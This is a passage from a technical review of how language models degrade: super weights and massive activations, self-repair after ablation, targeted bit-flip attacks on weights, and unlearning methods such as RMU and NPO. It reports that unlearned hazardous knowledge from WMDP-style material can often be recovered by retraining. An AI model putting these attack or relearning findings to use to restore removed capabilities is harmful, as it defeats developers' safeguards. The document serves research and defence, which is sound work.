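The marking was strict about form. One multiple-choice test accepted only answers in an exact phrase, and most of the tests had a filter that rejected repetitive text. Some of the tests also measured less than their names suggest. The programming test passed answers that contained recognisable code, whether or not it worked, and one mathematics test passed answers with enough signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and words like "therefore". The zeros are good evidence that the output was useless, but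 we can infer little from them about what the model still knew.

A less demanding test compares the probabilities that a damaged model gives to a fixed list of answers. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted two super weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Wesel found that Qwen3-MoE wrote gibberish without its super weights but still beat guessing on MMLU when he compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Some knowledge clearly survived in both models. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B scored at chance on the same kind of test, so if any knowledge survived in them, it no longer affected how they ranked the answers.

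A damaged model can also fail every test while its perplexity rises only modestly. When Ji and colleagues silenced 126 keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B, it scored zero on every test, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It still predicted that text better than the intact Qwen3-0.6B, which has a perplexity of 30.0 and answers 53% of the MMLU questions correctly.

This may be partly because the model reads different text under each measure. Perplexity is measured by having the model predict each token after correct, human-written text. When the model writes its own answer, it continues from its own output, so one bad token makes the next more likely to be bad. The Hopfield network similarly made few errors after a single update but failed completely once its output became its input.

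### Why would a model depend on so few numbers?

The leading explanation involves massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few fixed places in the lists of numbers passing between layers, mostly at the first token of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly within one layer. In Llama-7B, the super weight produces one of these values by multiplying an already large signal, and the residual connection carries the value unchanged through the rest of the model. Deleting the super weight reduces the value by 75%.

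Later layers appear to use the massive activation as a fixed reference. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it reads, even when none of them is relevant. Many heads put the surplus on the first token, called an attention sink, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested whether these sinks depend on the massive activation by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B. No attention sinks formed anywhere in the model. Without a sink, the heads presumably spread the surplus over ordinary words and mix in irrelevant information.

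*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares massive activations to bias terms, because these activations stay nearly the same size for every input. On this account, a very small part of the network produces a constant that the rest of the network has adapted to. This would explain why the critical neurons are the same for all texts, why they affect all tasks at once, and why halving their signals does little harm even though removing them does a lot.

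Two experiments suggest the account is incomplete. Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight in Llama-7B and then restored the massive activation by hand. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity remained at 721. The super weight acts on every token, so its effect on the other tokens must matter too. Ji and colleagues replaced the signals of the keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their average values, which should be nearly harmless if the neurons only supply constants. All four scores still fell to zero. But keystone sets are larger than Qin's sets and may include neurons with other functions.

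Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes an architectural change that suppresses massive activations but preserves the sinks. It suggests that massive activations arise because they help keep training stable. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they don't form at all if the attention modules have explicit bias parameters. If massive activations cause the fragility, models built this way should have no super weights. This is easy to check, and finding super weights in these models would count heavily against the explanation.

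### Random faults and deliberate ones

Computers often store each weight as 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight set the scale, and 23 hold the digits. Flipping one bit may change the weight by less than a millionth of its value, reverse its sign, or make it extremely large. Bits can flip by accident or because an attacker has gained access to the memory.

Security researchers were questioning the old idea of graceful degradation well before they knew about super weights. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) uses the phrase "graceless degradation" in its subtitle to describe networks under hardware fault attacks. Early attacks generally needed data and many runs of the model to find the bits that mattered.

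Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, compared random and deliberate changes to the signs of weights. In many of the 48 image classifiers they tested, each trained to recognise a thousand kinds of image, up to 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. In ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, two chosen flips removed 99.8% of its accuracy. Two flips also reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%, even though the two weights belonged to different experts in its mixture-of-experts architecture. One or two flips were enough to ruin models that locate objects in images.

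Many of the image classifiers are convolutional networks without attention, so attention sinks can't explain their fragility. Galil and colleagues point instead to errors in basic visual features, such as edges, which every later layer builds on. A reversed weight also differs from a deleted one because it supplies a wrong signal rather than none.

NETtalk's tolerance of noise in every weight and these classifiers' tolerance of 100,000 random flips therefore don't rule out extreme fragility. If ten of a classifier's 25 million weights were critical, 100,000 random flips would change 0.4% of the weights and have only about a 4% chance of hitting any of the ten. Testing a network with random faults, as engineers do for hardware that has to be reliable, reveals little about what an attacker could do.

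### Protecting the weights that matter

If a model depends on very few weights, protecting them adds little overhead. Galil and colleagues proposed guarding a small share of the most vulnerable sign bits, and found that this made networks considerably more resistant to their own attack. However, the attack got past several existing defences, including one that stores weights redundantly. Selective protection also depends on identifying the vulnerable bits, so an attacker who ranks them better, or who changes other bits, may find weights the defender left unguarded.

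Qin's group lists further options without testing them. Developers could penalise a model during training for depending on a few neurons, or silence neurons at random so that it learns to work without them. Operators could restrict who may change a deployed model, watch for unusual activity inside it, and keep a clean copy to restore. Restoring a clean copy would be particularly effective because the damage lies entirely in the stored weights.

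Super weights also affect compression. Engineers often round weights to save memory, which introduces small errors throughout the model. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding works noticeably better if the super weights and the massive activations keep their exact values.

### How far the likeness to hubs goes

Albert and colleagues found that networks with hubs withstand random failures but break up quickly when an attacker removes the hubs. In the scale-free network of a million nodes, breaking it up took perhaps 20 to 50 times as many random removals as targeted ones. Large neural networks show a similar but larger contrast, with a ratio of about 1,600 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

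Large language models resemble scale-free networks less closely when components fail at random. A scale-free network can lose 90% of its nodes this way and still keep a giant component, though a much smaller one. But when Ji and colleagues silenced about 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's neurons at random, its general knowledge score fell by nearly a third.

Unlike hubs, critical neurons have no more links than their neighbours, so a theory based on the wiring would give no reason to single them out. Researchers find them by running the model and observing its signals.

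The number of removals needed also grows differently with size. An attack on a scale-free network has to remove a fixed share of the nodes, so a network a hundred times as large requires a hundred times as many removals. Qin's group needed to remove three neurons in a model with half a billion weights and three in one with 72 billion. If that pattern continued, the critical share would shrink toward zero as models grew. These models are more like a star, a network in which every link runs to one central node. Removing the centre disconnects a star of any size, and a star with four interchangeable centres would disconnect once all four were removed.

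In percolation, a phase transition results from the combined effect of very many removals, so a formula based on averages can predict the threshold. The jump in Llama-3.2-1B is as steep as any in this field, but it involves only four neurons, too few to average over. It occurs when one function loses its last backup, and predicting it requires knowing which four neurons are involved.

Finally, an attack on hubs damages a network by cutting routes, whereas silencing critical neurons cuts almost none, and the residual connections continue to carry signals through every layer. The later layers still receive their input, but it lacks a value they rely on. This is more like the failure of power grids and computer networks that depend on each other, except that here the dependence is one-way, with all the layers that use the value depending on the layers that produce it.

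## Why do networks absorb many removals with little effect?

When Ji's group silenced 1,408 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its general-knowledge score fell by less than one point, although silencing 90 well-chosen neurons was enough to ruin the model. Most components can be removed with little effect because others do similar work, residual connections carry signals past the removed component, and later components change their output when an earlier one is removed. These mechanisms can stop compensating as removals accumulate, so performance can stay flat at first and then fall.

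### Spare copies

BERT, an early language model, has far more attention heads than it needs. Researchers could remove 70% to 90% of them with minimal loss, according to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). The review also describes an experiment on a six-layer model in which researchers ablated 48 heads one at a time, and only 17 of the ablations did substantial harm.

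In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts. But two attention heads that do different jobs across all text may do the same job on one narrow kind of sentence, so a model can have plenty of spare capacity for one task and none for another. Location also matters, as *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers are more distinctive than those in early and late layers.

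Larger models may have more overlap in what their components do. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that help two small models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The damage was about 30 times greater in the model with 14 million weights than in the one with 410 million, which has 16 times as many heads.

### Residual networks as ensembles

Spare heads don't explain why a network can lose an entire layer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared two networks that sort images into ten classes. One was a 15-layer VGG network without residual connections, and deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance. The other had 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks with a residual connection around each. Deleting most single blocks made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few that shrink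 the image had a modest effect.

Their explanation comes from writing out the sum. A block takes a signal y and passes on y + f(y), so after two blocks the output is:

y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

In a residual network with two blocks, the signal can travel through both blocks, either one alone, or neither, which makes four routes. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ routes, and deleting a block removes the half that run through it. VGG has a single route through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

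When Veit and colleagues deleted random blocks from a network, the error rate rose smoothly as they deleted more. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, it was still around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. They liken the network to an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined predictions get gradually worse as networks are removed.

The comparison is useful but loose, because all the routes share the same 54 blocks and so can't fail independently, as separately trained networks could. The number of routes is a poor guide to performance, since ten deletions leave only about one route in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, but 2⁴⁴ is about a thousandth of 2⁵⁴.) Short routes probably matter more. Most of the learning signal during training came through routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which deletions are less likely to break. With ten blocks gone, about 10% of the routes through exactly ten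 blocks survive, compared with 0.1% of all routes.

*On residual network depth* (2025) cites the observation that layers added later to a very deep, thin network bring only marginal benefits. Removing one of those layers should therefore have little effect.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The clearest early case of one component compensating for another comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the missing last word should be "Mary". They subtracted the logit of the wrong name ("John") from the logit of the right one ("Mary"). A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56.

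Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of all three with average values, the lead dropped by only 5% because other heads took over. Of the eight strongest replacements, four closely resembled the name movers, and the other four were cruder substitutes, including two that copied both names equally.

Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, because a network that loses random parts throughout training has a reason to learn backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model that had no dropout in its training. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named player plays professionally:

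1. Run the prompt and record how much each layer directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
2. Replace the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt, and repeat this with 15 such prompts.
3. Record every layer's contribution again.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response.

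Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it can add tolerance, as it did in Pan's digit classifiers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

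Some of this repair happens without any backup. Before the output stage, a transformer divides its list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. Ablating a head usually reduces this size, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes the remaining 14.5 grow by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they warn that the figure is rough.

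### Reaction or release

It is odd that models can compensate for ablation, since they never undergo it in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is finished. If that signal were missing, a later head would do the task instead. In support of this, they found that GPT-2's backup heads began copying names when given the input that the name mover heads normally receive. However, some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, did not seem to have replacements.

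They also describe a simpler possibility. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over its function. They think it unlikely that any single mechanism explains self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this subtraction is the general explanation. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal with a dial λ, from +1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each of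 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. Their proposed law is a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three settings typically predicted two others to within 9% of the component's range. This doesn't fit a backup that switches on when the core fails, which would stay flat at first and then rise. The slope was negative in 52 components. These counterweights oppose the core, and oppose it less as its signal fades. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested showed the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

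The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, at least for this task. The evidence for a universal mechanism is weaker, because Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question and chose components whose weights point to words about truth or falsehood. They also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30% figure, which is a share of a head's contribution on ordinary text.

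In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect between whole layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, mainly in the first two thirds of the model. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the size of the next layer's reversal changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer could instead push in the same direction as the missing output. GPT-2 and Phi models lacked this pattern, possibly because their designs include dropout. Since GPT-2 has backup heads, this correction between layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

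### Does repair grow with the model?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair at six sizes of Pythia, a family of models that all learned from the same text in the same order. They used the name task again and split the outcome into parts that add up exactly:

harm = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of normalisation

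Suppression comes from heads that normally lower the score of the predicted name. In one test, the researchers ablated enough heads at each size to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the test with the backup heads frozen at their normal output so those heads could not respond, and again with the suppressing heads frozen too.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall, backups frozen | Fall, backups and suppressors frozen |
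|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative number means that the lead grew. The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, while the three larger ones made up for less than half of it. Backups still helped in the largest model, since freezing them raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88. Suppression changed more between models. It lowered the lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had little suppression to release.

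The Pythia result can be consistent with the finding that larger models tolerate more pruning. When it loses a given fraction of its weights, a large model may lose a smaller share of a capability but repair less of that loss. The result covers only one task with template sentences, so it is too early to say that large models repair less in general.

Some capabilities may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched the rest of each model for a replacement. It found almost none, though the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

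### How redundancy makes a threshold

A simple calculation shows how spare copies can produce a threshold. Suppose a capability needs m steps, and each step has k interchangeable carriers, any one of which can do the whole job. If a fraction f of components is removed at random, a step loses all its carriers with probability fᵏ, and the capability survives with probability:

(1 − fᵏ)ᵐ

This is the path-survival formula for layered networks, with steps in place of layers and carriers in place of neurons. With thousands of neurons per layer, the threshold came only after more than 99% of them had been removed. The threshold drops to levels of damage that experiments often reach when each step has only a handful of carriers. The table gives the chance that a capability with five steps survives.

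| Components removed | 1 carrier per step | 4 carriers per step | 16 carriers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 8% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 7% | 87% |

With one carrier per step, the chance that the capability survives drops from the first removals. With four, it hardly changes at first, then falls by about 80 percentage points as the share of components removed rises from 40% to 80%. These figures are averages over many random removals. A single network loses the capability all at once, when the last carrier of any step is removed, but the number of removals this takes varies between networks.

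The calculation is an illustration, not fitted to a real model. Its most doubtful assumption is that carriers fail independently. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of several models to find two directions in the residual path that many heads share. Deleting those two directions reduced six models' ability to continue repeated sequences by 82% to 96%. If every carrier in the calculation also relied on one shared component, the chance of survival would be multiplied by 1 − f. With 20% of components removed and four carriers per step, that chance would be 79% instead of 99%, and the flat start would disappear.

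Targeted removal also violates the assumption. Anyone who knows which four carriers serve a step can end the capability by removing them, just as silencing four particular neurons was enough in Llama-3.2-1B.

### What single ablations miss

In the version with four carriers per step, ablating any one of the 20 carriers has no effect. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered, even though together they make up the entire capability.

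Real models come close to this. GPT-2 small still performed well on the name task when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the name-mover experiment. Removing the three heads changed the lead by 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from the separate ablations.

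Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a completely idle backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and look for candidates whose effect grows. This ranked a true backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. It works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. When they started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, no better than guessing.

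Testing every combination is impractical, since even the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified have 67 million subsets. To check whether the circuit was complete, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. They found no serious gap when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original lead. Even joint ablations can therefore miss serious gaps if the combinations are chosen at random.

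For the same reason, a flat start to a removal curve is weak evidence of a safety margin. In the table, four carriers per step and sixteen give almost identical results at 20% removed, but at 80% the chance of survival is 7% with four and 87% with sixteen. Measurements inside the model can reveal damage that doesn't show up in its score. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the model's lead fell by only 0.54.

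## Does unlearning remove a capability suddenly, and does it stay removed?

Unlearning often lowers a model's score on an unwanted skill to the level of guessing while most of the knowledge stays in the weights, and a little further training can then bring the skill back. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. Scores can also fail to reveal internal damage, as happened when Gupta's group rounded the weights of ten attention heads.

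Developers use unlearning to rid a trained model of private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They work from a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. The model's performance on either set can drop suddenly.

### Four methods

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and gradient ascent takes steps that raise it on the forget set. If π is the probability that the model gives to the original answer, the quantity to minimise is:

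L = average of log π over the forget set

Many versions add the ordinary training loss on the retain set, to protect everything else.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, changed the objective to take account of where the model started. With π₀ for the probability before unlearning and β for a positive constant, the objective of negative preference optimisation (NPO) is:

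L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss approaches its lower bound of zero as π, the probability the model assigns to the text being unlearned, falls, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound. As the NPO parameter β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that RMU trains the model to produce a list close to a random vector chosen beforehand for forget text, and nearly the same list as the original model for retain text. The later layers then receive noise when the text is about the unwanted subject.

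RMU comes from the work on WMDP, a set of 4,157 four-option questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner called CUT, which used the difference between the model's signals for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" instead of a random vector. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a language model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

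Selective pruning is the only one of the four that removes components. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron a score:

score = average signal size on the forget set / (average signal size on the retain set + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this 50 times. They recalculated partly because backup components may take over after each cut.

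### How the unwanted skill declines

Selective pruning shows how a capability declines as neurons are actually removed, and the decline is gradual. Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability from several families of models and describe the decline as "fairly continuous" in the number of neurons removed. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, accuracy at predicting code had dropped by about 35% when accuracy on other text was down 5%, and by about 80% when other text was down 20%. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on other text had doubled; these are increases in loss of 4.2 and 0.7. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

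The other methods leave every component in place, so performance can't be plotted against the fraction of components removed. It can be plotted against the strength of unlearning, but that can mean the number of training steps, the amount of material to forget or the distance the weights have moved, and the shape of the curve depends on which measure is used.

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of material to unlearn rose from 10% to 50%. Because accuracy is an average over many facts, the steady decline is little evidence of whether individual facts were lost abruptly.

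*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned values and tested the model along the way. Unlearning appeared only after the weights had moved past a threshold distance. Word-for-word repetition of the unwanted text declined first, and knowledge of its content declined later. The training that produced the unlearned weights may not have followed this straight line.

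*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a more sudden change. Its method samples several answers from the model and steers it towards those with the highest reward. Answers to the questions the model is meant to forget collapse within a single epoch (one pass through the data). Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct typically ends up producing only an end-of-text marker. General performance dips in the same epoch and then quickly recovers. An epoch contains many training steps, so the collapse may be less sudden than it looks.

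### Why gradient ascent can wreck the whole model

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on examples the model has already forgotten. For a model that chooses among options, the push on the right option's score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives that option. In ordinary training this shrinks as the model improves, from 0.5 when π is 50% to 0.01 when π is 99%. In gradient ascent it grows from 0.01 to 0.5 and then towards 1, and it stays near 1 however small π becomes. The weights therefore keep changing long after the model has forgotten the forget set, which is a problem because other tasks use the same weights.

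NPO multiplies each example's push by a factor that fades as the example is forgotten:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

The factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it is 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-class model, this slows the movement away from the original weights. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps therefore moves the weights ten times as far under gradient ascent, but eventually adds only a fixed distance under NPO.

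They tested both on TOFU, a set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, using a language model with 7 billion weights that had learned all the answers. The main measure, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on the authors to be forgotten. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success.

| Authors to forget | Gradient ascent | NPO with a retain term |
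|---|---|---|
| 2 | succeeds at the sixth step, then fails | succeeds |
| 10 | never reaches 0.05 | succeeds |
| 20 | never reaches 0.05 | succeeds |
| 100 | does worse than NPO | reaches about 0.001, but succeeds once the retain term is given more weight |
| 180 | not reported | succeeds once the retain term is given more weight |

When gradient ascent was used to make a model forget 10 authors, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its output became gibberish. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop.

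Forget quality exaggerates how suddenly a model deteriorates because it is a p-value, which shrinks much faster than the difference it measures grows. With 300 answers from each model, a gap of 0.1 between the two distributions gives a p-value of about 0.1, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.00001, and a gap of 0.3 gives about 4 × 10⁻¹². The loss of general usefulness is better evidence of a real collapse. The theory describes weights that drift at a constant speed, so any sudden drop in performance must come from how performance depends on the weights. NETtalk likewise tolerated random changes to its weights up to a certain size.

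*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that none of the words in the prompt had much influence on a collapsed model's output. The unlearning loss penalises whole passages, in which most words have nothing to do with the unwanted fact, so the model seems to lose its dependence on ordinary words too. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a condition under which unlearning becomes unstable, and finds that updates do more damage when the forget and retain examples affect the weights in similar ways.

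NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that NPO, like gradient ascent, can severely harm a model and produce false "I don't know" answers. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) avoids ascent by training a copy of the model to memorise the unwanted data with ordinary gradient descent, then deriving the unlearned model from that copy.

### Retraining on other facts

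Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether any knowledge remained after CUT. They trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's internal signals, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded on the intact model in fewer than 50 steps but had still not succeeded on the unlearned model after 2,500. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the knowledge.

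Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a harder test. They count a fact as removed only if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not reflect the change.

To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, researchers made a model unlearn 785 facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The retraining can't teach the model those 157, so if it answers questions about them correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights.

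In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, across three collections of facts from the original training. The 88% includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had survived even after allowing for them. For example, if the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, 88% of that is 57%, which is about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

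Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain tasks fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material. A model can thus lose its general abilities and still keep the facts that the unlearning was meant to remove.

The exception is facts that a model learned late. Researchers fine-tuned the model on random birthdays and then unlearned them. Recovery was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, but still high for RMU. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to erase. Models also learn TOFU's fictitious author profiles through fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove something learned in the original training.

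A failed recovery is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a successful recovery is that it remained. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Their test also can't measure skills such as programming, which don't split into independent facts. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that deleting neurons would remove a skill more thoroughly than covering it up, but did not test whether their pruned models could relearn.

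Later work shows that retraining can restore an unlearned capability even when it doesn't involve the forgotten subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports recovery from examples that exclude the forgotten content but share its sentence patterns. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights back almost directly along the path they had taken during unlearning. This reversal is possible only if unlearning left the weights close to the old solution.

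Newer unlearning methods have made recovery slower. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared models unlearned with several methods, all starting at about 40% accuracy on WMDP, by retraining them on the unwanted subject. Models unlearned with the paper's own method, LOCUS, generally recovered more slowly under heavier retraining, but all the models recovered.

### What makes removal last

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared models with nearly the same outputs but different training histories. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both Korean and English text until their outputs were nearly identical. They did the same with an untrained network. Judged by their outputs, both imitators were equally poor at Korean.

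Lee and colleagues then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the formerly blank one learned about as slowly as the English-only model. Since the outputs had matched, testing only the models' ordinary answers could not have predicted the difference.

Lee and colleagues made unlearning last by using distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. They suppressed the unwanted skills with an ordinary method, then distilled the result into a fresh network, which learned the wanted skills but not most of the suppressed ones. A variant called UNDO uses less compute by partly scrambling the suppressed model's weights and then repairing the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. The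 advantage was less clear on WMDP, where UNDO lowered the general-knowledge score of a model with 2 billion weights by about 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Another approach is to keep the knowledge out of most of the network from the start. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some neurons and attention heads for an unwanted subject. During training, text labelled as belonging to that subject could change only the reserved weights, which they set to zero afterwards. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, they reserved one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish, about 3% of each. Training can thus concentrate most of a skill in a small, separate part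 of a network, which doesn't happen naturally.

They also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to bring the loss back to that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million tokens |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
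| Reserved weights, later set to zero | 92 million tokens |

Recovery after RMU took about a seventh as much text as in the two best cases. Unlike earlier relearning tests, this one included models that had never read the articles. Comparison with those models makes clear that 13 million tokens is too few for a model to learn biology from the beginning.

Reserving weights works less well after a model's main training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge from an already trained model into removable experts. When the method only restricted which weights the new training could change, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the experts were removed, because its original weights still held the knowledge. The method needed two further mechanisms to remove it.

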